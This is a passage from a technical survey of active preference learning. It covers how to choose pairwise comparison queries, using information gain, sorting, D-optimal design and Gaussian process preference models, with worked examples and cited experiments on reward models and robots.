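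Information gain accounts for unequal uncertainty directly. For a pair of items, it is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) times the posterior variance of the gap between their scores. Choosing the pair with the higher information gain therefore means asking about a pair that nobody has compared before one whose hundred comparisons split evenly.

Glickman and Jensen (2005), in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, apply this idea to tournaments. They choose the pairings with the highest expected information gain about the players' strengths. In simulated tournaments of at least 16 rounds, their method did better than both random pairing and a system used in chess, but almost all real chess tournaments of this kind have fewer than ten rounds.

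### Sorting as an acquisition rule

Calculating information gain for every pair is slow when there are many items. In *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, Maystre and Grossglauser (2015) tried the much simpler method of sorting the items repeatedly with a standard algorithm.

Quicksort picks an item at random, compares every other item with it, and splits them into a better group and a worse group. It then does the same within each group. As the groups shrink, the items being compared tend to be closer in quality, like the pairs an adaptive rule would choose. Quicksort also never compares the same pair twice in one sort, so it cannot keep repeating a comparison between tied items. Maystre and Grossglauser sort the items repeatedly until the label budget runs out, discard the sorted orders, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the answers.

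They compared this with random selection, uncertainty sampling and two Bayesian rules based on information gain. They measured how far each item's final rank was from its true rank, and repeated each experiment ten times.

- **Simulated scores, 200 items.** The Bayesian rules did best, with uncertainty sampling almost level and sorting slightly behind. All of them clearly beat random selection.
- **Sushi, 100 types.** The answers came from 5,000 people who had each ranked ten types. After one full sort, just under 1,000 comparisons, sorting did as well as the Bayesian rules. Choosing 10,000 pairs took a fraction of a second by sorting and several hours by the Bayesian rules.
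- **Animated images, 6,120 items.** The question was which image better expressed happiness. After a million comparisons, the error from random selection was 14% larger than with Quicksort and 23% larger than with Mergesort, another sorting algorithm. Mergesort needed about half as many comparisons as random selection to reach any given error.

Uncertainty sampling got steadily worse on the sushi data as the budget grew, because it concentrated on a few pairs that were hard to separate. On the images, the full version was too slow to run, and a faster one that compared each item with its two nearest neighbors had more than five times the error of random selection.

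Only the sushi experiment used real people's answers. For the images, Maystre and Grossglauser fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 106,887 human choices and then simulated new answers from it, so the model was correct by construction. The comparison favored the rules that need more computation in one respect, since it used the settings that had worked best for them in hindsight, while sorting has no settings to tune.

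The paper's theory supports sorting less strongly than its experiments do. Repeated sorting recovers nearly all the correct ranks with a number of comparisons proportional to n log⁶ n, compared with n² for random selection. Ignoring constants, n log⁶ n is smaller than n² only when there are more than about 24 million items.

Later work has narrowed the difference in computing time. Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, sped up the selection of pairs by information gain. Their method approximates the posterior, skips many of the candidate pairs and chooses pairs in batches. On real and simulated data, it produced more accurate scores than the existing methods they tested.

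Sorting still has an advantage when the noise is severe. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (Webb and Picinali, 2025) simulated listening tests with 8, 16 and 32 sounds and flipped between 10% and 40% of the answers at random. A rule that paired sounds with similar running scores, while spreading the comparisons across all the sounds, consistently gave the best rankings. A Bayesian rule was generally the most robust for estimating scores, but did less well than other rules when the answers were very noisy. Webb and Picinali suggest that noise can make the Bayesian rule's predictions of information gain misleading. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random selection.

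### Estimating a score and picking a winner

Comparing two equally good summaries can be an excellent way to estimate the score of one of them, but it cannot show which is better, however many times the comparison is repeated. Suppose a new summary is exactly as good as an old one whose score is well established. Each comparison between them provides 0.25 of information about the new score, which is the maximum, and 100 comparisons reduce its standard error to about 0.2.

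Near-ties are almost as bad, because when the score gap δ is small, identifying the better item with 95% reliability takes about 11/δ² answers. A gap of 0.5, where people choose the better item 62% of the time, takes about 43 answers, and a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,100. A rule designed to settle every pair will therefore use most of its answers on the closest ones, as uncertainty sampling did with the sushi. Serving the worse of two nearly equal summaries does almost no harm, so a system's designers can stop comparing them once the plausible gap is too small to matter.

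## Models with several unknown weights

A reader choosing between two summaries may care about length, tone and spelling, so a model of that reader needs a weight for each. If a model has only one unknown weight, the best query is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. This rule can fail when there are several unknown weights, because the answer that is hardest to predict may concern a weight that has already been estimated precisely.

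### Factor models and linear reward models

A factor model describes every user and every item by a short list of numbers. To score an item for a user, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Stanford's lecturers write this as

score of item j for user i = Uᵢ · Vⱼ + Zⱼ

where U is the user vector, V is the item vector and Z is the item's general appeal, which is the same for everyone. Suppose the two entries stand for brevity and formality, and a reader has the user vector (1, −0.5). This reader likes brevity and mildly dislikes formality. Summary A has the item vector (2, 1), summary B has (1, 2), and their general appeal is equal. A scores 1.5 and B scores 0, so under the Bradley-Terry model the reader picks A 82% of the time.

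A program usually learns a factor model's user and item vectors from many users' answers, so their entries may not match any named quality. A linear reward model uses measurable features, such as a summary's word count or a car's distance from the center of its lane, and only the weights are unknown. Once the item vectors are known, a factor model has the same form, and the same selection rules apply to both.

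### What one comparison can reveal

Let u be the unknown weights and x the difference between the two options' feature vectors. The score gap is then u · x. For summaries A and B, x is (1, −1), so the gap is the weight on brevity minus the weight on formality. A reader with weights of 5 and 3.5 would also pick A 82% of the time, so no number of comparisons between A and B could distinguish these two readers.

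The derivation is the same as for the Rasch model, except that each of the two differentiations now produces a factor of x, so the Fisher information is p(1 − p)xxᵀ.

Here xxᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the ith and jth entries of x. It gives zero information in every direction perpendicular to x.

The posterior covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each weight on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. In the Laplace approximation, each answer adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the inverse of Σ. Suppose both weights start with a variance of 1 and the model predicts a 50/50 answer for A against B. The answer cuts the variance of the difference between the weights from 2 to 1.33 and leaves the variance of their sum at 2. The system has to ask about a different pair to learn about the sum.

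### D-, A- and E-optimal selection

For a single unknown weight, less uncertainty means a smaller variance, but the plausible values of several weights fill an ellipse or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and statisticians measure its size in several ways.

- **D-optimal selection** picks the query that most shrinks the volume of the region, which means maximizing the determinant of Σ⁻¹.
- **A-optimal selection** minimizes the average variance of the weights.
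- **E-optimal selection** minimizes the variance in the direction where the model is least certain.

D-optimal selection is especially convenient because its gain has a short formula. Write w for p(1 − p).

1. The answer changes Σ⁻¹ to Σ⁻¹ + wxxᵀ, which equals Σ⁻¹(I + wΣxxᵀ), where I is the identity matrix.
2. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so the answer multiplies the determinant of Σ⁻¹ by that of I + wΣxxᵀ.
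3. The matrix I + wΣxxᵀ leaves every vector perpendicular to x unchanged and multiplies the vector Σx by 1 + wxᵀΣx. Its determinant is therefore 1 + wxᵀΣx.
4. Taking logs gives the D-optimal gain, log(1 + wxᵀΣx).

The quantity xᵀΣx is the posterior variance of the score gap between the two options. The gain from a query is therefore largest when the model is unsure about the gap, though w reduces the gain when the answer is already predictable. A program can compute the gain for thousands of candidate queries without inverting a matrix for each one. Engineers use the same formula on the internal features of language models.

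Suppose a system has learned that readers barely care whether a summary uses British or American spelling but differ widely over length. The weight on spelling has a variance of 0.1 and the weight on length has a variance of 4, so Σ = diag(0.1, 4). One candidate query pairs two summaries that differ by one unit on spelling, and another pairs two that differ by one unit on length.

| Query | Prediction at the current estimate | w | Variance of the gap | D-optimal gain | Information gain (bits) |
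|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 50/50 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| Length | 90/10 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Uncertainty sampling would choose the spelling query, although the length query's D-optimal gain is over twelve times as large. The other two criteria also rank the length query higher. It cuts the larger variance from 4 to 2.9, while the spelling query leaves that variance at 4 and lowers the total variance by only 0.002.

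Changing a feature's units can make the criteria disagree. Measuring length in hundreds of words instead of single words multiplies its weight by 100 and the variance of that weight by 10,000, so A- and E-optimal selection would favor queries that reduce that variance. The D-optimal gain stays the same because the changes in x and Σ cancel in xᵀΣx.

Half the D-optimal gain, converted to bits, approximates the information gain. For the length query this gives 0.22 bits, close to the exact 0.24. But the approximation fails when the weights are very uncertain. If the prediction is 50/50 and the variance of the gap is above 12, the formula exceeds one bit, the most information a choice between two options can provide. Early in learning, D-optimal selection can therefore overvalue comparisons between extremely different options. Calculating the information gain directly avoids this error.

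D-optimal selection also discourages repetition. After one length query, a second has a gain of only 0.23 if the prediction stays at 90/10. To a first approximation, the new Σ does not depend on the person's answer, so a program can update Σ after each pick and choose a whole batch before any labels arrive. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) build batches with a determinantal point process, a related tool that favors sets of queries that are informative and unlike one another. It performed best of the batch methods they developed.

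### Teaching robots by comparison

Robotics researchers have often used linear reward models. In a typical driving task, the features are the car's distance from the lane center, its speed, its heading and its distance from another car. A person watches two short drives and picks the better one.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had a program construct the drives. It searched over continuous controls for the pair of drives that would remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. On a driving task, it converged on the right weights faster than methods that did not choose their queries or did not construct them. Stanford's lecturers describe another driving experiment in which the car drove erratically before any queries, followed its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

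Volume removal has the flaw, described earlier, of giving two identical options the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that with K options, the score is at most 1 − 1/K, and that it reaches this limit when all K answers are equally likely, as they are for K copies of the same motion.

The error comes from measuring volume before rescaling the posterior. When a person picks one of two identical motions, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every setting of the weights by one half. The query-selection rule counts this as removing half the volume, but rescaling restores every probability to its previous value.

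Queries whose options are nearly identical have almost the same problem. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot learning how fast a user wants it to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 meters per second. To split the range in half, the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, but the user cannot tell these speeds apart.

Information gain avoids the flaw because it scores identical options at zero, and it takes about as much computation as volume removal. It learned faster on all four tasks in the simulations mentioned earlier. For each task, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 sets of weights at random and used both rules to select from 500,000 candidate queries. They measured the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Adding an "About Equal" answer helped volume removal considerably, since identical options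 no longer scored best, but information gain still performed better.

In the user study, each participant answered 15 queries from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each query. The difference in how easy they found the queries was statistically significant on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced more pairs that participants could not tell apart, and this difference was significant in the driving task and in a task where a robot tossed an object into baskets.

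*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later journal version of this work, withdraws the 2019 paper's guarantee for greedy sequences of queries. The guarantee relies on diminishing returns, which can fail when each answer affects which query comes next. The experimental results do not depend on the guarantee.

Constructing queries also takes time. Another user study from the journal version used volume removal to choose queries. Participants waited about 45 seconds for each one, and several complained. At that rate, 15 queries mean waiting more than eleven minutes. Selecting queries from a stored pool is quicker, and preparing them in batches lets people answer several before the next calculation.

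### Precise weights or correct choices

Some applications don't need an accurate estimate of every weight. If a reward model only has to predict which option a person will choose, the sign of the score gap is enough. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the standard designs therefore waste labels. These are D-optimal selection and G-optimal selection, which minimizes the largest variance of any predicted gap. Both aim to narrow the confidence intervals around the gaps, whether or not an interval crosses zero. If the plausible gap between two summaries runs from 1 to 5, its size is very uncertain, but its sign already shows which summary the reader prefers.

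Their alternative scores each query by its remaining uncertainty:

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated gap|

This is how much the interval must shrink to stop crossing zero. It is negative when the choice is already settled. In the hypothetical examples below, the plausible range extends two standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

| Query | Estimated gap | Plausible range | D-optimal gain | Remaining uncertainty |
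|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 0.04 | −1.0 |
| Examples | 1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Tone | 0.2 | −0.6 to 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Headings | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.2 |

A pure width rule would select the query about length, uncertainty sampling the one about headings, D-optimal selection the one about examples, and Zhao and Jun's rule the one about tone. The objection is therefore weaker against D-optimal selection than against a pure width rule. The factor p(1 − p) lowers the length query's score because a gap of 3 makes the answer fairly predictable, but it does not take into account whether the interval crosses zero.

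Zhao and Jun prove that the difference can be large in a simple case where each of d queries depends on its own weight. All the true gaps are 1 except for one smaller gap, ε. A width-based rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so every query receives about as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as d/ε². Their rule drops each query once its interval excludes zero, so the total grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 queries and a smallest gap of 0.1, the width-based rule uses roughly 10,000 labels and theirs uses 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

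The constants matter in practice, since a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,100 answers to settle with 95% reliability. Spreading answers evenly across the queries would take about 110,000, while stopping early on the easy ones would take about 2,200. That is still about a fiftyfold saving, but half of the 2,200 answers concern one pair that the person barely distinguishes. The example also excludes any sharing of information between queries, and that sharing is the main attraction of a linear model.

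For more general cases, Zhao and Jun analyze a more elaborate algorithm that plans its labels in rounds. They prove that the leading term in its label count is close to the minimum any method could achieve, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the largest gap. The guarantee assumes that no query depended on an earlier answer, so people must answer all the main queries a second time at the end.

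Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule with human labels on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. They trained only linear weights, using features from a small, fixed language model, Gemma 2. Every method chose 50 queries at a time, and they averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. Their rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal selection and two other active methods. D-optimal selection did well early but then stopped improving much, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually almost caught up.

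The next test was whether the trained reward models could pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, as judged by two larger reward models. On average, the new rule did better than all five alternatives at each of three label budgets, but its advantage over D-optimal selection was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Because both judges were models, this test does not show whether people would notice the difference.

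In a synthetic experiment by Zhao and Jun, uncertainty sampling did much worse than the other methods, including random selection. The experiment used 100 pairs described by 15 features. Sixty pairs had large gaps, while the other 40 had small gaps and, apart from the direction of the true weights, shared a single direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those 40, learned little about the remaining directions, and left many of the large-gap pairs with wide intervals. The round-based algorithm did best, but the experiment counted the pairs whose intervals excluded zero, which is what that algorithm is designed to achieve. It also used at least 10,048 labels, about 100 for every pair.

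Whether the new rule is better therefore depends on how the reward model is used. The rule treats a mistake about a near-tie as no less serious than a mistake about a large gap, but reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the scores, so reversing a near-tie barely affects it. Zhao and Jun leave open how better predictions of individual choices affect the final language model.

### What theory proves about choosing queries

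*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) compares active learning with passive learning, in which queries come from a distribution the learner cannot control. It assumes the weights are never negative and add up to 1, and it treats predicting a person's choices and recovering the weights as separate goals.

If answers contain no noise, passive learning can predict new choices efficiently but may never recover the weights. Suppose every query pairs a summary with one that is better on all features. Every reader picks the better summary, whatever their weights, so no number of answers can show how a reader trades one feature against another. The model would still perfectly predict the answers to future queries of the same kind.

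An active learner can construct queries that force a trade-off. Ge and colleagues use such queries to run a binary search on each weight in turn. The number of queries needed to get within a distance ε of the true weights grows as m log(√m/ε), where m is the number of features. For ten features and a distance of 0.01, exact halving would take at most 72 queries.

Noise affects both approaches in ways that narrow the gap between them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, readers sometimes pick the worse summary, and how often they do so reveals the size of the difference in scores, which perfectly consistent answers would not show. Passive learning can then recover the weights, with an error that shrinks as √(m/n) after n answers, if the queries vary enough in every direction.

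The active algorithm has to repeat each query and take a majority vote. In the example with ten features, the hardest queries have a choice probability less than 0.001 above one half, and the formula in the proof gives tens of millions of repetitions per query. This is only an upper limit, so the true requirement may be far lower. But the number of labels in the active proof also grows as 1/ε², so the theory proves an exponential saving only for noiseless answers, not for Bradley-Terry answers.

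Selection can still compensate for an unbalanced pool. Suppose 95% of the candidate pairs differ by one unit on length alone and 5% differ by one unit on tone alone, with all answers near 50/50 and prior variances of 1. After 100 random queries, about five concern tone, and the variance of the tone weight is 0.44. Dividing the 100 queries equally between length and tone would reduce that variance to 0.07, which would take about 1,000 queries with random selection. If the pool already contained equal numbers of both kinds of pair, random selection would do almost as well as D-optimal selection. Checking the variety of a pool is therefore an easy way to judge whether selection is worthwhile.

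### Learning one new user's weights

Factor models are particularly useful for personalization because most of the learning can happen before a new user arrives. Earlier users' answers determine the item vectors, so the system only has to find the new user's short vector. The spread of weights among earlier users also provides the starting Σ. In the example of spelling and length, D-optimal selection would begin with length, where readers differ, even if the system could predict most readers' answers.

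A rough calculation shows why a few answers may be enough. Suppose a user vector has five entries, each with a prior variance of 1, and the system can ask evenly matched queries whose options differ by 2 on one entry. Each answer adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 unit of information about that entry. Three answers per entry, or 15 in all, reduce every standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. Reaching the same precision for a user with 1,000 separate weights would take 3,000 answers. Most of this difference comes from having fewer unknowns, and would remain even if the system asked about each entry in a fixed order.

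A good starting estimate also reduces the number of queries needed. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, simulated users gave a robot one demonstration before answering comparisons. Ten queries then produced as accurate an estimate of the weights as 30 queries without the demonstration on a driving task, 35 on a lunar landing task and 20 on a task with a robot arm. Volume removal selected all the queries, so the reduction was due to the demonstration. Three demonstrations worked less well than one for the robot arm, where good demonstrations are harder to give and poor ones can make the starting estimate less accurate.

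Fifteen people also trained a physical robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the arm trained with comparisons to be better at the task and preferred training it that way, although they did not find that method significantly easier. The study did not test random queries, so it supports asking for comparisons more than it supports any rule for choosing them.

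All of this assumes that the features can express what the user wants. A single weight on word count cannot describe a reader who prefers summaries of about 150 words to both shorter and longer ones. Each answer from this reader would still add p(1 − p)xxᵀ to Σ⁻¹, so the model's calculated uncertainty would keep shrinking even though more questions would not fix its wrong predictions.

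## Gaussian process models of preference

A Gaussian process can model a reader who prefers summaries of about 150 words, because it allows the score to rise and then fall as length increases. It mainly assumes that similar options have similar scores.

### A probability distribution over functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions rather than single numbers. In this example, each draw from it is a curve that gives a score to every possible length. The scores at any handful of lengths follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets how closely any two of them are related. A common choice is the radial basis function kernel:

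k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The constant s² is the variance of each score before any labels arrive. The length scale ℓ controls how far apart two options can be before their scores become practically unrelated. If ℓ is 50 words, the scores of 150-word and 160-word summaries have a correlation of 0.98. The correlation is 0.14 between 150 and 250 words, and practically zero between 150 and 400.

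If a system could learn the exact score at 150 words, the variance of every other score would fall from 1 to 1 minus its squared correlation with that score. The variance would be 0.04 at 160 words but 0.98 at 250, so uncertainty is low near the data and returns to its original level further away. In a linear model, by contrast, a label about short summaries also reduces the uncertainty about very long ones.

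### From scores to comparisons

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, adapted the method to people who choose between options instead of reporting scores. They put a Gaussian process on a hidden score function f, and assumed that a person compares two scores after normally distributed noise with variance σ² has shifted each one:

P(A over B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2σ))

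The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve very similar to the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. In units where √2σ equals 1, a score gap of 1 gives A an 84% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 98%.

The posterior has no exact formula, so Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation. They proved that finding the posterior's peak is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower peak. On five numerical datasets converted into comparisons, their model predicted new comparisons significantly better than a support vector machine on three and about as well on the other two. They left query selection by information gain to future work.

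Houlsby and colleagues took up that idea in 2011. They worked directly with the score gap, g(A, B) = f(A) − f(B). A difference between normal variables is also normal, so g has a Gaussian process of its own. Its kernel comes from expanding the covariance of two gaps:

Cov(f(A) − f(B), f(C) − f(D)) = k(A, C) + k(B, D) − k(A, D) − k(B, C)

This preference kernel measures how much an answer about one pair reveals about another. With a length scale of 50 words, the gap between 150 and 250 words has a correlation of 0.99 with the gap between 160 and 240, and almost none with the gap between 400 and 500. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the gap, so the probabilities of the two answers add to one.

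The kernel also gives the variance of a single gap, k(A, A) + k(B, B) − 2k(A, B). Before any labels arrive, the variance is 1.73 for lengths of 150 and 250 words but only 0.04 for 150 and 160. Under this prior, it is fairly certain that near-copies have almost equal scores.

### Information gain in closed form

Information gain is the predictive uncertainty about an answer minus the expected noise in that answer. Houlsby and colleagues found a formula for it that depends only on the posterior mean μ and variance v of the score gap.

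1. A person picks A when the gap plus a noise term with variance 1 is above zero. That sum is normal with mean μ and variance v + 1, so the average prediction is Φ(μ/√(v + 1)). The predictive uncertainty is the entropy h of that probability.
2. If the gap were known to be g, the answer noise would be h(Φ(g)). Averaging this over the plausible gaps requires an integral with no exact solution.
3. The bell curve exp(−g²/(π ln 2)) closely matches h(Φ(g)). Houlsby and colleagues derived it by expanding the logarithm of h(Φ(g)) around g = 0. The odd terms are zero by symmetry, and they kept the squared one.
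4. The average of a bell curve over a normal distribution does have an exact formula. Writing C² for π ln 2 / 2, or about 1.09, it is C/√(v + C²) × exp(−μ²/(2(v + C²))).
5. Subtracting this from the predictive uncertainty gives the result:

information gain ≈ h(Φ(μ/√(v + 1))) − C/√(v + C²) × exp(−μ²/(2(v + C²)))

The bell curve's error never exceeds 0.003 bits and is largest at a gap of about 2.05. The curve slightly overstates the noise there, so the formula can return a gain just below zero when v is tiny. This hardly affects selection, because such queries would provide almost no information.

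When the prediction is 50/50, μ is zero and the formula simplifies to 1 − C/√(v + C²). The table gives the result for a pair with a very uncertain gap, a pair that earlier labels have shown to be nearly tied, and an option paired with itself. It also includes one pair with a less even prediction.

| Query | Mean gap | Variance of gap | Prediction | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain pair | 0 | 4 | 50/50 | 0.54 |
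| Known near-tie | 0 | 0.01 | 50/50 | 0.005 |
| Uncertain pair, A ahead | 1 | 4 | 67/33 | 0.49 |
| Option against itself | 0 | 0 | 50/50 | 0 |

Even the pair with a 67/33 prediction offers about a hundred times as much information as the known near-tie, which uncertainty sampling would choose first.

An option compared with itself has a gap of zero, with no variance, so the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0. No query can score lower, because information gain cannot be negative. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, proved that comparing an option with itself also scores zero under their version of the rule.

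Approximating the posterior can lose more information than the bell-curve approximation does. On a cancer dataset, Houlsby and colleagues used extensive simulation to find the query with the highest information gain, then measured how far the chosen query fell short of it. The bell-curve approximation alone lost 0.16% of the available information. The loss rose to about 7% when they also approximated the posterior by expectation propagation, which refines a normal approximation one answer at a time, and to about 40% with the Laplace approximation. This test involved classification rather than comparisons, but the Laplace approximation remains popular for preferences because it is fast.

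### Tests against other selection rules

Houlsby and colleagues compared information gain with random selection and several other rules for choosing examples from fixed pools of labeled data. For the classification datasets, they counted the labels each rule needed to reach 97.5% of the performance achieved with the whole pool. On average, all the other rules needed more labels than information gain. The next best rule, which chose examples to reduce expected errors on the test set, needed a median of 1.4 extra labels. It also took much more computation and required the test cases in advance.

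Information gain also beat random selection on the three preference datasets, though on one of them it started poorly. Houlsby and colleagues suggest that the kernel settings, which they had fixed for the whole experiment, may have been a poor fit for the first few labels. They advise choosing the first few queries at random and then fitting the settings to the answers.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on robots. They compared a Gaussian process with queries chosen by information gain, the same model with random queries, and a linear model with queries chosen by information gain. In simulations of driving and of tossing an object into baskets, simulated users gave noisy answers to up to 200 queries from each method.

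When the users' true scores were a curved function of the features, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than the linear model. When the true scores were linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up. Active selection clearly beat random selection on both tasks.

The advantage over random selection depended partly on the choice of test set. Most randomly generated drives were dull, with the car moving slightly back and forth, so Bıyık and colleagues tested the models on a deliberately varied set of behaviors. They note that if most of the test drives had been dull, random selection could have appeared to do as well or better, because its training queries would have been mostly dull too.

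They then asked ten people to teach a real robot a form of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot could vary the speed and angle of its shot but did not know where the targets were. Each method learned from 15 comparisons, and five more random comparisons served as a test. The results, with standard errors, were:

| Method | Test accuracy | Rating of the robot's best shot (1 to 9) |
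|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active queries | 74% ± 4 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 62% ± 6 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear model, active queries | 62% ± 7 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The active Gaussian process did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures (p < 0.05), but the study was small, and the difference in accuracy was six of the 50 test answers. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of queries. A linear model always rates an extreme speed and angle highest, so it cannot represent a preference for a target in the middle, however well its queries are chosen.

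### Recent applications

Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, used a Gaussian process to tune the vibration of a game controller for 13 people. Four settings controlled the strength, rhythm and feel of each vibration. Each person made 40 comparisons, selected by information gain, in about 13 minutes. The models then correctly predicted 48 of 52 choices (92.3%) in a short test, though the test included easy pairs, such as the predicted best vibration against the worst. The study shows that 40 comparisons can be enough to predict choices like these. It had no random baseline, so it does not show whether selecting the comparisons by information gain helped.

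Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, and the model used the rating to set the noise level for that answer. If someone was "very unsure", a score gap of 1 implied only about a 54% chance of choosing the better vibration, so the answer had little effect on the posterior. The rating was available only after a query was answered, so the system used an average noise level when choosing queries.

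A random baseline is available in Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*. A simulated clinician compared patients with different combinations of 13 Parkinson's disease symptoms, and the aim was to estimate how often one drug's outcome would be preferable to another's. All methods began with the same 20 random comparisons and refitted the kernel after every answer. When the drugs had moderately different effects, the mean squared errors were:

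| Labels | Random selection | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0124 | 0.0132 |
| 80 | 0.0106 | 0.0087 |
| 120 | 0.0060 | 0.0033 |
| 150 | 0.0047 | 0.0017 |

Information gain had no advantage over random selection at 40 labels, but its error at 120 labels was lower than that of random selection at 150. When the drugs had nearly identical effects, information gain did better from 40 labels onward. A rule aimed directly at the treatment estimate outperformed information gain when the drugs differed.

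### Choosing the kernel

A Gaussian process's uncertainty depends heavily on its length scale. In the earlier example, which assumed a length scale of 50 words, learning the exact score at 150 words left 98% of the variance at 250 words. With a length scale of 500, only 4% would remain, and a query about 250-word summaries would appear to offer little information. If the reader's opinion actually changes within 50 words, some of the model's predictions will be wrong despite their low uncertainty. If the length scale is too short, almost every new option looks equally uncertain, and information gain loses much of its advantage over random selection.

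The kernel's shape matters too. Zhang and colleagues state that they assume preferences vary smoothly. But if a reader rejects any summary longer than one page, their preference changes abruptly at that length, and a radial basis function kernel would blur the change. *DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree, which can represent a cutoff directly.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people making moral choices, such as which patient should receive a kidney. They chose queries by information gain using a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, and also fitted a linear model to the answers. When the simulated people scored options with a fixed linear function, information gain beat random selection. When they used a shallow decision tree instead, information gain was only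 marginally better after 30 comparisons if there were many features, and no better or worse if there were few.

Chu and Ghahramani fit the length scale and noise level by maximizing the evidence, the probability the model gives to all the answers so far. But *Self-Correcting Bayesian Optimization through Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) notes that the evidence often has several peaks. One peak may correspond to a wiggly function with little noise, and another to a smooth function with a lot of noise. A system would choose different queries depending on which of these explanations it used.

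*Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes* (2022) warns that a poor fit leads to poor queries, which can in turn keep the fit poor. It proposes averaging over many plausible settings. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of information gain that averages over settings but rewards only what an answer reveals about the scores. Averaging usually requires Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many samples from the posterior and is much slower than fitting one setting.

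### Many labels and many features

The standard computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of distinct options in the comparisons. Repeated comparisons among the same options add little time. When Chu and Ghahramani increased the number of comparisons among 201 documents from 100 to 1,000, the computing time barely changed. But if every query shows two new options, doubling the number of labels makes each update take eight times as long. With 100,000 labels, the covariance matrix alone would have 40 billion entries and fill 320 gigabytes.

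Sparse Gaussian processes reduce computation by summarizing n options with m representative locations, called inducing points. According to *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025), the computation is then proportional to nm² instead of n³. For 200,000 options and 1,000 inducing points, that is 40,000 times less, though it can still be too much for very large datasets. In *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes*, Bui, Ashman and Turner (2025) relaxed an assumption of the standard approximation to allow smaller variance at the training points. Their version matched or outperformed the standard one with the same amount of computation, but they tested how well it fitted data rather than how well it chose queries.

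Another problem is that when options have many features, each answer gives almost no information about other options. If two options differ by one length scale on every feature, the correlation between their scores is 0.61 with one feature, 0.37 with two and 0.007 with ten. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) puts the practical limit at around ten inputs, beyond which a Gaussian process needs some way to reduce their number.

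The limit is not strict, because a longer length scale or a linear kernel lets each answer inform predictions about less similar items. Chu and Ghahramani's model predicted 82% of comparisons correctly on a dataset with 60 features, using 300 training comparisons. A separate length scale for each feature can also help by letting the model ignore unimportant features, but the model needs enough comparisons to fit all the length scales. Separate length scales cut the error from 12.9% to 10.4% on housing data with 13 features and 700 comparisons, but raised it from 14.4% to 16.6% on a chemistry dataset with 27 features and 100 comparisons.

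A language model represents each response with thousands of internal features. Deep kernel learning trains a neural network to compress these into a few features, which a Gaussian process takes as input. The Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. If the network gives an accurate response and a subtly false one nearly the same features, the Gaussian process will predict nearly equal scores with very little uncertainty about the difference, and a method that selects queries by information gain will not select the comparison.

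## Estimating uncertainty in neural reward models

A neural reward model learns its own features along with its scores, so model uncertainty has to include uncertainty about the features. Bayes' rule defines the correct posterior, but no computer can store it. A normal approximation works well for linear models, but it needs a covariance matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For a model with 417 million parameters, that matrix would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ entries and take up 700 petabytes. A normal approximation also fits poorly because the posterior has many separate peaks, since very different parameter settings can explain the same labels.

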